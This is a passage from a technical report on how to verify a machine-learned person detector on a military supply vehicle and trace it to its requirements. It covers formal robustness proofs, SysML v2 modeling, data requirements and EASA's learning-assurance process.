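| Cut-down YOLO object detector, 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still identifies the object after small pixel changes | 66 of 72 proved |
| VGG-16 classifier, 138 million weights | Small changes to between one and all pixels don't change the answer | 18 of 18 proved |
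| Classifiers for indoor robots | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 millimeters, don't change the answer | 93 of 100 proved, 6 disproved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Small pixel changes don't change the answer | None of 45 proved, 36 disproved |

Each of these rules applies to one stored image and small changes to it. For the supply vehicle, such a proof would be good evidence for a requirement like DET-8, which limits the effect of a named change in the input, because it would cover every small change to an image, while testers can only try some. But it wouldn't cover a person who isn't in the stored images, so it can't replace the encounters for DET-7. The scale is also well short of what the vehicle needs. A 640 by 480 camera image has more than 100 times as many pixels as the YOLO example, and a camera on a gravel track moves by much more than a hundredth of a millimeter.

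The proof programs make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 in the competition, including the overall winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The organizers accept a claimed proof unless another program produces a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 checks, one program reported proofs for all 200, and the runner-up reported 123. A matrix entry marked "proved" should therefore name the program and its version, and preferably a second program that got the same result. In the longer term, the organizers want the programs to produce proofs that other software can check.

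When a network has only a few inputs, engineers can verify it without analyzing its interior by rounding the inputs to a grid and checking every point, as *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes for ACAS Xu. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that, for simplified versions of ACAS Xu, well-designed networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries in the system's lookup table, and a small extra table corrects the rest. The matrix entry for such a system needs no confidence bound because the check covers every grid point, but the entry should still state how the system handles inputs between those points.

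Even complete agreement with the table would not prove that two aircraft stay apart. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from collisions and calculated backward, one second at a time, to find which positions and recommendations could have led to them. They made the task easier for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies straight, but still found cases in which the early networks steered an aircraft into a collision. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove that a version with rounded inputs was safe. The properties in the 2017 study concerned single recommendations, while a collision depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft moves in between. For the same reason, SYS-12 needs its own row in the vehicle's matrix, with evidence from the complete vehicle,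 even if the detector has been shown to meet all its requirements.

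## How can a learned component be represented in a SysML model?

A team could keep the six fields of the DET-7 verification matrix entry in a spreadsheet, but an engineer reading the design might never come across it. In a SysML model, the person detector can be a block like any other part, with links to its requirements and tests. SysML has no standard element for a training dataset or a list of weak slices, so the team has to decide where to record them.

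MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, worked on this problem for the Pentagon's developmental testing office. In *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024) added an AI planner to the Army Research Laboratory's SysML model of an autonomous ground vehicle with cameras, radar and laser scanners. They considered how each kind of SysML diagram could help a tester.

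### What each diagram contributes

The recommendations carry over easily to the supply vehicle:

| Diagram | What it records | Example for the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Block diagrams | The AI component's inputs and outputs, and the parts it exchanges them with | Camera images in, list of boxes out |
| Constraint diagram | The range of acceptable outputs | Scores from 0 to 1, sent within 0.3 seconds |
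| Requirements diagram | Which derived requirements concern AI | DET-7, with its confidence level and test set |
| Parametric diagram | The conditions in which the system has to work | Daylight, gravel or dirt, visibility of at least 50 meters |
| Activity diagram | The steps of retraining, and who performs them | Collect images, label them, train, retest, approve |
| Sequence diagram | The messages before and after the AI component | Image, list of boxes, stop message, brake command |

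Testers who can't interpret a component's internals have to test it at its boundary, which the block diagrams show. From the diagrams, they can identify which inputs to vary and which other parts would receive a wrong output. This doesn't require understanding the weights, so this recommendation loses the least when applied to a neural network.

The constraints on outputs suit a route planner better than a detector. Software can compare a proposed route with a map and reject one that crosses a river. To check the detector's boxes this way, the software would need to know where the people are, and the detector is there to find them. The constraints can therefore cover only the form and timing of the detector's output, as DET-4 does.

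Pomales and colleagues propose a stereotype that marks a derived requirement as concerning AI and gives it extra fields. DET-7 could then hold its confidence level in a field that a tool can search, rather than in its text. A similar stereotype on the block would record the type of AI model, the library it came from, its training dataset, and any data the model has taken in since deployment.

They also want testers to compare the conditions in the parametric diagram with the training data. If each image has a record of the light and track surface, a short script could reveal that DET-5 includes dirt tracks but 95% of the images show gravel.

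The activity diagram addresses retraining. Pomales and colleagues expect that repeating every test each time a model changes will often be too expensive, so they recommend automated tests and a diagram that shows where the system collects data on its own performance. Such a diagram makes retesting a visible step with a named person responsible for it, but engineers can't use it to predict which detections a new weights.bin will make worse.

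Pomales and colleagues acknowledge that modeling an AI system won't give it common sense and that "rigorous behavioral testing is still required".

### Does this help testers?

Pomales and colleagues left that question to future work, planning to measure how useful each recommendation is to people who test AI. MITRE does not appear to have published such a measurement since. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), the nearest follow-up and by the same lead researcher, proposes checklists that a test lead fills in with the program manager. The checklist for derived requirements has 14 items, such as whether the program has defined the limits of the deployed hardware. If it has, testers should test to those limits, and if not, they should test the hardware until it fails. None of the items covers whether a requirement has a link to evidence.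 In September 2025, the researchers were still looking for programs to try the checklists.

The Department of Defense nevertheless names model-based systems engineering, the practice of keeping the design in models like these, as a key enabler of its new approach to testing. That may be justified for conventional systems, but the evidence for learned components still consists of worked examples.

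Colombi, Jacques and Stern (2025) of the Air Force Institute of Technology added test results to a SysML model in *Advancing DOD Test & Evaluation Through a System Profile*. An existing industry extension for testing has 126 kinds of element and 79 kinds of relation, so they made a smaller one that uses the Pentagon's vocabulary. A "test card" describes a planned test and links to the requirements it verifies. Each run of the test is a "test point", which records the date, the measured response, the result, and the exact configuration of the system under test. They tried the extension on a student-built six-rotor drone for photographing damage to buildings, and found that it supported every planning task they had listed.

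The configuration field suits the detector well because it can tie a result to version 12 of weights.bin. The result fields are less suitable. A test point can be "Pass", "Fail", "Inconclusive" or "Not Recorded", which works for a single encounter with a person. For a technical measure such as the detection rate, an engineer enters a threshold and a current value and chooses a rating, such as "Threshold Met". The 99.97% from field series F-3 is above the 99.9% threshold, so most engineers would choose "Threshold Met", even though the confidence bound is below the threshold. The team would have to add a field for the bound and base the rating on that.

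### Modeling the engineering work

A retraining diagram describes the engineers' work rather than the vehicle's behavior. Confiance.ai, a French research program on trustworthy AI for industry, has built a much larger model of this kind. Awadid, Robert and Langlois (2024) argue in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* that conventional systems engineering has detailed standards, but nobody has formally described the process of building a machine learning component for a critical system. They therefore modeled that process and the software workbench that supports it. They used Arcadia, an established French method, and its modeling tool, Capella, instead of SysML, and had to commission a plug-in because Capella couldn't represent everything they needed.

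The model consists of activities, the people who perform them, and the items they pass to each other. An engineer can open "evaluate the trained model", find "evaluate robustness" inside it, and inside that find a procedure for running the trained model on disturbed data. The order of activities reflects Confiance.ai's advice, such as attempting a mathematical proof of robustness only after tests go well, because proofs require a lot of resources.

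For the supply vehicle, such a model could improve the evidence for DET-8, which limits the effect of motion blur. A link from DET-8 to a test report shows that someone ran a test. A further link to the modeled procedure would let a reviewer check whether the engineers ran the test as recommended. As of early 2024, however, the model did not cover every engineering step. The program had tried each method on its own use case but had not yet tried several in sequence on a single use case.

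In related work from the program, *Engineering Dependable AI Systems* outlines a model-based framework for developing and operating such systems, and Obeo's *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using Assurance Cases* describes how engineers can use assurance cases to decide what verification an AI system needs.

SysML can also describe the training process in more detail. *Model-Driven Engineering Method to Support the Formalization of Machine Learning using SysML* (2023) defines stereotypes for data sources, data preparation and learning algorithms, and uses a state diagram to set the order of the tasks. A team could use these to describe how it produced weights.bin precisely enough for another team to follow, but the description would not cover the file's contents.

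### From the model to a simulated robot and back

All of these models depend on someone entering the test results. In June 2026, Baras, Damera and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a method, partly funded by the Army Research Laboratory, that automates much of this. *IDDMBSE* (short for "integrated data-driven and model-based systems engineering") objects to the common practice of plugging a learned component into a system model as a black box and writing the safety argument afterwards.

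The method first separates the requirements that engineers can check by calculation, before anything runs, from those they can check only by experiment. For the supply vehicle, they can calculate the braking distance on a known surface, but they need experiments to check DET-7. Experiments take a lot of resources, so the researchers use calculation to eliminate as many designs as possible and simulate only the rest.

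They also rank requirements by sensitivity, meaning how much a result changes when one design value changes. In the stopping formula, for example, another 0.1 seconds of detector delay at 20 km/h adds 0.56 meters to the stopping distance, while a drop in deceleration from 3 to 2.5 m/s² adds about 1 meter. A team can use these two figures to decide whether to spend money on a faster computer or better brakes.

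The second part of the method connects SysML blocks to working robot software. Many robots use ROS 2, an open-source framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. An engineer labels each block in the SysML model with the node and settings that correspond to it. The researchers' tool then does the following:

1. It reads the labeled model and writes the configuration that starts the robot software.
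2. It runs the software in a simulator, on many computers at once.
3. It collects the measurements and puts them back into the SysML model.

The tool keeps the general description of a part separate from the software for a particular product. For example, one block lists a laser scanner's range, resolution and cost, and a separate description covers how to run a given brand in a given simulator. If the team changes simulators, the SysML model and its trace links stay the same.

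In the first case study, the researchers chose sensors for a ground robot. Thirteen yes-or-no choices gave 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets. The researchers used calculations to narrow these to 92, then simulated only seven before picking one. This greatly reduced the number of simulations, but it relies on the calculations. If the formulas underrate a set of sensors, that set is never simulated, and the researchers can't detect the mistake from the results.

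In another case, the tool wrote results back into the model. Three robots each had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, and an optimization program planned their routes. The tool scored the route each robot drove, giving a positive score if it met the requirement and a negative score if it did not. It wrote the scores, 0.199, −0.04 and 0.999, into the robots' respective blocks, where an engineer could see that robot 2 had narrowly failed. Baras and colleagues say that the positive scores "certify" the other two robots, which is too strong because each score describes one route, and one success is very little evidence of how often a robot would fail.

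Neither of these cases measures a learned component. The one that involves learned perception uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that adds a safety margin to a detector's output. Suppose a team has 999 labeled objects and measures how far each box would have to grow to cover the whole object. It sorts the 999 distances and takes the 990th, which might be 30 centimeters. If it then enlarges every new box by 30 centimeters on each side, the following holds with α = 0.01:

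P(the object lies inside the enlarged box) ≥ 1 − α

The method works with any detector and requires no knowledge of how the network operates. The engineers choose α, so they can record it in the SysML model and weigh it against other design values. A smaller α means larger boxes, and a robot might find no way past an obstacle if the boxes are very large.

The guarantee holds only if the labeled objects come from situations like those the robot will meet, and Baras and colleagues used their simulator to produce such data. The 99% is also an average, so coverage can be lower for some subsets of the data, just as a detection rate can. Enlarging the boxes doesn't help if the detector misses a person and draws no box. Baras and colleagues show that the margins steer a simulated robot clear of obstacles it would otherwise have passed too closely, but they report no detection rate, collision rate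 or measured coverage. The case shows that the tools can handle a learned component, but not how much safer the component becomes.

They consider SysML version 1 the method's main limitation. Their tool could reach the running software only through a commercial modeling program and a link to MATLAB, a connection they call brittle and tied to one vendor. They are now rebuilding the method on SysML version 2.

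### What version 2 changes

Version 1 of SysML adapts UML, a notation for designing software. Version 2 is built instead on the Kernel Modeling Language, which gives each element a formally defined meaning. These definitions matter when a program reads the model, because it can't infer what the modeler meant as a person might. OMG is developing tests to check whether each vendor's tool follows the specification.

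Engineers can write a SysML version 2 model as text as well as draw it. They can then store the text in the same version control system as the software, which shows each change. If someone relaxes the required detection rate from 0.999 to 0.99, a reviewer sees one changed line, whereas the change could easily go unnoticed in a diagram.

A test program could run the detector on the stored images and write the result into the model through the programming interface, without anyone copying figures by hand. *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models* (2026) describes a version 1 method in which SysML test cases run an engineering model and return the results, with links to the requirements. The method can't simply be moved to version 2, because version 2 doesn't standardize how a model runs. The most promising replacement is an outside testing tool that reads and writes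 the model through the interface, but nobody on the project has designed one yet.

Defense programs are at an early stage of moving to SysML version 2. *Systems Modeling Language Version 2 Transition Guidance* (2026), from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSW(R&E), advises them to write a transition plan, learn the text notation and the interface, and run a pilot. A program that starts modeling a learned component now should probably use version 2 for that part, even if the rest of its model stays in version 1 for a while.

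### Recording uncertainty in the model

Version 2 has no built-in way to describe what engineers don't know. Zhang, Li and Yue (2026), in *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2*, propose an extension based on a separate OMG standard for uncertainty. It has labels for several things:

- a belief, which is a part of the model that the modeler thinks is right but isn't sure of
- the source of the doubt, such as missing information or a sensor with too little resolution
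- the uncertain event or value, and whether more information could reduce the uncertainty
- the effect on other parts of the system, and the risk

One example is a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead. In the original model, the car receives a radar signal and decides whether to brake. Zhang and colleagues added a second path, marked as high risk, in which the radar is blocked and the car never makes that decision. An engineer investigating a failure to brake can follow the links back to the radar. To do the same for the supply vehicle, the team would have to write down what happens after the detector misses someone.

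A belief can also be set to expire, after 30 days in the example. The vehicle team could do this with the detector's test results, so that those from summer field tests would expire before the first snow.

The extension works less well for representing why the detector misses a person. In the example, the radar has a property that is true when something blocks it, and a computer can evaluate that condition. An equivalent condition for the detector would have to identify the images in which the detector will miss a person. If the engineers could write that condition, they could fix the detector. They can record partial causes, such as deep shade, but not the causes of misses that nobody has explained.

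A detection rate needs different treatment from a tolerance. In another example, a wheel has a diameter of 33 inches with a possible error of 1.5%, so every wheel within tolerance measures between 32.505 and 33.495 inches, and engineers can carry those two limits through an analysis. A detection rate of 99.9% sets no such limit on the next encounter, in which the detector either reports the person or doesn't.

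Zhang and colleagues applied the extension to seven existing models totaling 3,685 lines of text, and marked 115 elements as uncertain. They don't describe any of the models as containing a neural network, and 55 of the 115 elements came from a model of a mining ship in an online game. Only one element, the wheel diameter, was a measurable quantity. They added all the labels by hand and say that wider use will require software to check the labels for consistency. Zhang and colleagues showed that the labels fit into version 2, but didn't test whether the labels help engineers find problems.

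### The person detector in version 2

The fragment below describes the detector, DET-7, and the field series F-3. It omits the units and connections a full model would have.

```
package PersonDetection {
  private import ScalarValues::*;
  private import VerificationCases::*;

  item def Image;
  item def BoxList;
  enum def Surface { gravel; dirt; clay; }

  part def PersonDetector {
    in item image : Image;
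    out item boxes : BoxList;
    attribute weightsVersion : String;
    attribute weightsChecksum : String;
    attribute trainingData : String;
  }

  part detector : PersonDetector {
    attribute redefines weightsVersion = "12";
    attribute redefines weightsChecksum = "9f3a27c1";
    attribute redefines trainingData = "track images, version 4";
  }

  constraint def OperatingDomain {
    in speed : Real;        // km/h
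    in visibility : Real;   // meters
    in daylight : Boolean;
    in surface : Surface;
    speed <= 20 and visibility >= 50 and daylight and
      (surface == Surface::gravel or surface == Surface::dirt)
  }

  requirement <'DET-7'> detectionRate {
    doc /* The detector shall report a standing person in the
           vehicle's path by a distance of 15 meters in at least
           99.9% of encounters, shown with 95% confidence. */
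    subject d : PersonDetector;
    attribute lowerBound : Real;
    assume constraint domain : OperatingDomain;
    require constraint { lowerBound >= 0.999 }
  }

  satisfy detectionRate by detector;

  verification seriesF3 {
    subject d : PersonDetector = detector;
    attribute encounters : Integer = 3000;
    attribute misses : Integer = 1;
    objective {
      verify detectionRate { redefines lowerBound = 0.9984; }
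    }
    return verdict : VerdictKind = VerdictKind::inconclusive;
  }
}
```

The fragment identifies which detector the team means. The checksum is a short code computed from the contents of weights.bin, so a changed file will almost certainly have a different one. If the contractor delivers version 13, a script can list every requirement whose evidence still comes from version 12. The lines beginning with "in item" and "out item" define the interface, and an engineer working on the brake controller can rely on them without knowing how the network works.

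It also settles what the evidence is. The requirement compares the confidence bound, not the observed rate, with 0.999, which avoids the mistake of marking the threshold as met. But a tool that only evaluates the comparison would find it false and might report a failure. The test has not shown that the detector is too weak, either. The team therefore needs a rule for the verdict, with the same 95% confidence in both directions. For 3,000 encounters, it works out as follows:

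| Misses | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | A detector below 99.9% would do this well less than 5% of the time |
| 1 to 6 | Inconclusive | The true rate could be on either side of 99.9% |
| 7 or more | Fail | A detector at 99.9% or above would do this badly less than 5% of the time |

A constraint on the operating domain solves only part of the problem. A script can reject encounters whose speed, visibility, light or surface falls outside the limits, but this does not show that the remaining encounters cover the domain. The domain includes wet gravel, and series F-3 had no wet tracks. All 3,000 encounters satisfy the constraint, but so would 3,000 encounters at noon on the same dry stretch. The team has to add a coverage figure and the known weak slices, and SysML does not flag their absence.

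The line "satisfy detectionRate by detector" is the weak point, because it would be just as valid in SysML if weights.bin contained random numbers. The brake controller's link leads to code an engineer can read, but the detector's leads only to a version number, a checksum and a dataset name. The verification case is evidence that the detector usually works, but the SysML model contains no explanation of why it should work.

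A language model could save the team a lot of work by drafting the *satisfy* and *verify* links for hundreds of requirements, but it can't supply the missing specification of what a person looks like.

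## Can links to data and training records replace links to code?

In the SysML model, the training dataset is the only item behind the *satisfy* link for DET-7 that could help explain why the detector works. The main proposal for repairing the chain of links starts from that dataset. A team would trace a requirement first to a requirement on the training data, then to a dataset, a training run, a version of the weights and a test result.

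### Data as detailed requirements

Engineers refine requirements until they are detailed enough to build from. A programmer can build from a rule such as BCS-4, but a training program builds from labeled examples. Mattioli and colleagues therefore suggest that in supervised learning the data "could be considered as detailed requirements". They would treat the network's structure and settings the same way.

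If training data are treated as requirements, each labeled image becomes a requirement that the detector shall output specific boxes for that image. Such a requirement is complete, and anyone can check it. But trained detectors usually get some of their own training images wrong, and no program would accept a brake controller that violated 2% of its detailed requirements. A detector that got every image right might have memorized them, including any wrong labels. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a trained model is "correct by construction" for its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so training can't also serve as verification.

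The idea works better when the requirement applies to the dataset as a whole. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists what such requirements can specify, including the data's sources, volume, freshness and quality thresholds, and treats each as a testable obligation on the process that produces the data. Salay and Czarnecki want to replace the missing software specification with a dataset specification and the strongest partial description of behavior that engineers can write. The partial description can help enforce the dataset specification. For example, their rule that pedestrians are under eight feet tall can catch a bad label, even though it is useless for recognizing a person. If a bounding box and the measured distance imply a person four meters tall, someone should recheck the image.

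For systems built on language models, *Reshaping the SDLC* describes a variant in which teams use test data, scoring rules and thresholds as the specification. Failing such a test set clearly violates the specification, but a pass covers only the cases in the set.

### One chain for people in low light

DET-5 limits the detector to daylight, but suppose the army wants the vehicle to keep driving at dusk. The team adds DET-10: in light of 5 to 100 lux, the detector shall report an upright person in the vehicle's path by a distance of 15 meters in at least 99% of encounters, shown with 95% confidence. The team accepts a lower rate than in DET-7 because few encounters happen at dusk.

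To turn this into a data requirement, the engineers first work out how dusk changes the images. The camera needs a longer exposure, perhaps 30 milliseconds. A person crossing the track at 1.5 m/s moves 4.5 centimeters in that time and blurs, so the dataset needs people who are walking as well as people standing still. The team divides the low-light images into five bands of brightness, four kinds of background, and walking or still, which makes 40 combinations. It then writes three requirements:

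- DAT-1: the training set shall contain at least 500 low-light images for each of the 40 combinations, showing at least 400 different people at 25 or more places.
- DAT-2: the labelers shall leave no more than 1% of the people in these images unmarked.
- DAT-3: no person or place in the test set shall appear in the training or validation set.

The finished chain might look like this:

| Link | Record |
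|---|---|
| System requirement | SYS-12: stop before striking a person |
| Derived requirement | DET-10: 99% of encounters in low light |
| Data requirements | DAT-1, DAT-2, DAT-3 |
| Dataset | Track images, version 5: 21,400 low-light images of 412 people at 26 places; a second team checked 1,000 people and found 4 unmarked |
| Training run | Run 31: dataset version, training code, settings, starting weights, random seed |
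| Model version | weights.bin, version 13, with its checksum |
| Test slice | Field series F-4: 473 low-light encounters, 1 missed; pass |

DAT-1 requires 20,000 images in all, and that number needs a source, as the 10 meters in DET-1 did. The team can estimate it from trial runs, since no formula gives it. Suppose the detector misses 0.8% of recorded low-light encounters after training on 5,000 low-light images, and 0.4% after training on 10,000. If the trend continues, training on 20,000 would lower the rate to about 0.2%. That reduction from 0.4% to 0.2% would raise the chance of passing the planned field test, which allows at most one miss in 473 encounters, from about 44% to about 76%.

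The estimate assumes that the new images are as varied as the old ones, which is why DAT-1 also counts people and places.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Civil aviation has worked out this kind of chain in the most detail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version learning assurance. This is the planned work that gives confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the result meets its requirements.

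Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing, while learning assurance follows a W. According to *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, the W came from an earlier joint study by the two. The first half of the W goes down through data and training and up through tests of the trained network. The second half goes down as engineers turn that network into software for the aircraft's computer, and up through tests of the finished product.

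In March 2024, EASA set out the steps in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. For the detector, the team would do roughly the following:

1. Write the requirements on the component and its data, and define the component's operating domain. Link each condition in that domain to a condition for the whole vehicle where one exists, such as image brightness to dusk.
2. Collect and label the images, check them against the data requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. Keep a record that leads from each prepared image back to its source, through steps that someone else can repeat.
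3. Before training, write down the network's structure, how the starting weights are chosen, the expected results, and how the loss function relates to the measures of performance.
4. Train the network. Keep the training curves and validation results, and record any later change, such as deleting weights to save memory.
5. Test the trained network against its requirements, and check that the test cases cover every requirement.
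6. Convert the network for the vehicle's computer, run the test set again and explain any difference.

EASA expects this work to produce some requirements with no parent, which NASA calls self-derived. For example, the team might halve the resolution of every image so that the network runs fast enough. A person at 15 meters would then be half as many pixels tall, which could affect DET-7. EASA wants such requirements sent back to the system engineers and safety assessors, who might otherwise not learn of them.

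The links in the last step are as good as those for conventional software. Once training ends, weights.bin gives one output for each image, so it is a complete specification for the programmers who put it on the vehicle's computer. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that the model description they receive leaves out the learning rate and the loss function, which matter only in training. The programmers have to reproduce the network's mathematical operations accurately, and testers can check that they did. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), engineers transfer the network in ONNX, a widely used file format, and extract its trained values with a script. Traceability therefore breaks between the data and the trained weights.

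The first step is also difficult. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) call traceability from the system's operating domain to the component's domain and then to the network a key remaining challenge, because EASA sets objectives without prescribing tools. They propose tables that define each condition and its range. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, these tables produced a more detailed definition than earlier ones for the same use. But such a system works with a few distances, angles and speeds. For images, EASA says that nobody can codify every possible background.

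### The standard is still a draft

None of this binds a US defense program, and much of it isn't final even in Europe. EASA's proposed third issue of the concept paper, dated June 3, adds guidance for more autonomous systems and covers reinforcement learning. EASA took comments on it until August 12 (EASA, 2026). Binding rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would incorporate them into the rules for each area of aviation.

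Two bodies are writing the joint standard. SAE International, a US-based engineering society, calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. A program office that wants to cite the standard should check whether that date has held.

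The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning with weights that stay fixed after training. The committee also says engineers can't use it if the safety analysis gives a result above level C on aviation's criticality scale, which runs from A (most critical) to E. The person detector would meet the first limit but probably not the second, because a missed person could die, and aviation usually puts failures that can kill at level A or B. So the defense program with the most to gain from the standard might be outside its scope, unless something else on the vehicle also protects people.

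AMLAS, short for the assurance of machine learning in autonomous systems, is already available and has no such limit. Richard Hawkins and colleagues published the University of York method in 2021, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the sources for ED-324. It has six stages, from defining the component's role in the system's safety to deploying it, and its records are much like those in EASA's process. The main difference is that each stage also produces part of an assurance case. For DAT-1, the team would have to show that the dataset has 21,400 low-light images and also argue that 20,000 is enough. A reviewer could then challenge the trial runs behind the 20,000 figure. The Pentagon already recommends assurance cases, so AMLAS would be a useful addition for a defense program.

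### Good data does not guarantee good behavior

The stopping formula connects DET-1 and the brake requirements to SYS-12, but nothing similar connects DAT-1 to DET-10. If a team collected all 20,000 images, labeled them perfectly and ended training after ten minutes, it could meet every data requirement with a detector that would miss nearly everyone. Two training runs on the same data with different random starting weights can also produce one detector that handles dusk well and one that doesn't, even though the links from DET-10 to the dataset would be identical for both.

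According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a related concern that the ED-324 draft focuses on how engineers develop a model and includes too little on evaluating the one they deploy.

Statistical learning theory does offer a mathematical link from data to behavior, and EASA asks applicants to provide one, in the form of a generalization bound. Such a bound limits the gap G between a network's error rate on its training data and its error rate in use. One well-known version is

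G < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of network is. It is the largest number of examples that networks of this type can fit however the examples are labeled.

Suppose d is one million, which is modest for a network with millions of weights. With 20 million training images and δ = 0.05, the gap could be as large as 43 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that for large networks these bounds are often too loose to help without an unreasonable amount of data. For now it points applicants to bounds that don't depend on the network's complexity, which they can get from a large separate test set. The team would then be relying again on the evidence in the last row of its chain.

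Defenders of data links can accept all this, because they don't rely on the links alone. EASA also requires tests of the trained network against its requirements, and Salay and Czarnecki pair the dataset specification with a partial specification of behavior. In conventional software, too, a *satisfy* link doesn't prove that the code meets the requirement.

The data link can also help the team find out why a detector failed, which test results alone can't do. Suppose version 13 had missed 12 people in series F-4, 9 of them in rain ponchos. From the test result, the team would know only that the detector failed. If it traced the detector back to the dataset, it might find 40 images of ponchos among the 21,400, which would give it a likely cause and something to try. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA wrote that a model's behavior "cannot be separated from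 the data and learning process used to develop it". That is a good reason to keep the records, although good records don't guarantee a good detector.

Defense engineering already treats some manufacturing this way. For welds, defense programs specify the welder's qualifications, the materials and the temperature, and also test samples. But engineers can use physics to connect those records to the finished weld, as they can with the steel in a brake disc. They have no similar way to connect 500 extra training images to a model's behavior.

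A team can strengthen the data link by testing it. EASA wants an analysis of how stable the learning process is when, for example, engineers replace some data or change the random starting weights. If ten runs on dataset version 5 all miss between 0.1% and 0.3% of recorded low-light encounters, the team has some reason to credit the data. If the runs range from 0.1% to 4%, the 0.1% result came partly from luck, and the next retraining may not repeat it. The team can also train the detector once without the low-light images. If it still finds people at dusk, DAT-1 was not the reason it met DET-10.

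DAT-1 should therefore have its own row in the verification matrix, with a status based on counts and label checks. The status of DET-10 should depend only on tests of the detector.

### Links to single images or parts of the network

Removing a whole group of images gives a coarse link. Training-data attribution tries to make a much finer one by tracing a particular output back to the individual training images that caused it. If the detector misses a person in image x, for example, attribution estimates how its loss on x would change if training image z had never been in the dataset.

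An exact answer requires another training run without z. With 200,000 training images and 10 hours per run, checking each image this way would take about 228 years on one machine. Influence functions replace the retraining with an estimate:

change in L(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, n is the number of training images, and each ∇ lists how strongly a loss depends on each weight. H describes how those dependencies change as the weights change. A positive result means that removing z would make the detector worse on x.

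The formula has two main weaknesses. For a network with 10 million weights, H has 100 trillion entries, so practical methods use rough approximations of it. The derivation also assumes that training ended at a single best set of weights, which doesn't happen with large networks. Estimates from the older methods have often matched real retraining poorly. Newer methods that calculate backward through the whole training run do much better, but they need more computation, and their result applies to one run with one random seed, so they might identify a different image as the influential one on another run.

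Deleting one of 21,400 low-light images would also usually change the detector less than retraining with a new random seed would. Attribution is therefore more useful as a search tool than as a trace link. If the detector reports a fence post as a person, a list of the 50 most influential images might reveal a batch in which a labeler marked fence posts as people. An engineer can then confirm the mistake by looking at the images, without relying on the attribution formula.

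Groups of training data are a better unit for the trace record. The team could retrain the detector 40 times, each time leaving out the data for one of the 40 combinations in DAT-1. At 10 hours per run, this would take 400 hours. The results would show which combinations the detector needs, and the team could then change DAT-1 to require more data for those and less for the rest.

Requirements can also be linked to parts of the network itself, though so far the most dependable links concern the numerical values inside it rather than what those values represent. The engineers on the helicopter weight estimator set bounds on the values in each intermediate layer and calculate whether the network stays within them. An engineer can trace each bound to a named layer and verify it. This wouldn't help with DET-10, because a layer's values could stay within bounds while the detector missed everyone.

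A meaningful link would tie DET-10 to a group of weights that handles people at dusk. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues found recognizable parts in a language model and edited one by hand, which is the best evidence that this may become possible. To use such a group as a trace link, the team would have to switch it off and confirm that the detector then misses people at dusk but otherwise works almost as before. The team would also have to repeat the search after every retraining, since the same function may end up in different weights. It also shouldn't rely on a single analysis, because Ladner and Althoff found that a common technique gives different features after one word is replaced with a synonym. For now, a program can use these methods to investigate failures, but it shouldn't mark a requirement as met because of them.

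### What to repeat after retraining

A detailed chain helps most when something changes. Earlier, any change to weights.bin made every link to the detector suspect at once. With records of data and training, the team can separate the cases:

| Change | What can stay | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Add images and retrain | Label checks on the old images; timing, if the network's structure is the same | Label checks on the new images; all detection tests; any check that compares camera images with the training set |
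| Round the weights for a smaller computer | Dataset and training records | Comparison with the original network; detection and timing tests on the new computer |
| Fit a new camera | Brake controller tests | Data requirements; the human-viewer limit in DET-9; all detection tests |
| Raise DET-10 from 99% to 99.5% | Weights and recorded results | The number of images in DAT-1; the number of test encounters; the verdict |

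The first row still contains "all detection tests", and no amount of record keeping removes it.

EASA warns that going back to the data or the training settings after a failed test may also invalidate the test set and require a new, independent one. Programs have to budget for this before fielding, since Pentagon policy lets them choose what triggers new tests.

### Better on average, worse in places

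Even a successful update can make the detector worse for some people. Suppose the team runs an old and a new version on the same 10,000 recorded encounters, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version failed | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The improvement is real, because if the versions were equally good, the 500 encounters with a changed result would almost never split as unevenly as 300 to 200. But the old version handled half of the 400 encounters that the new version fails. An operator who had learned where the old detector was weak would be unprepared for those failures.

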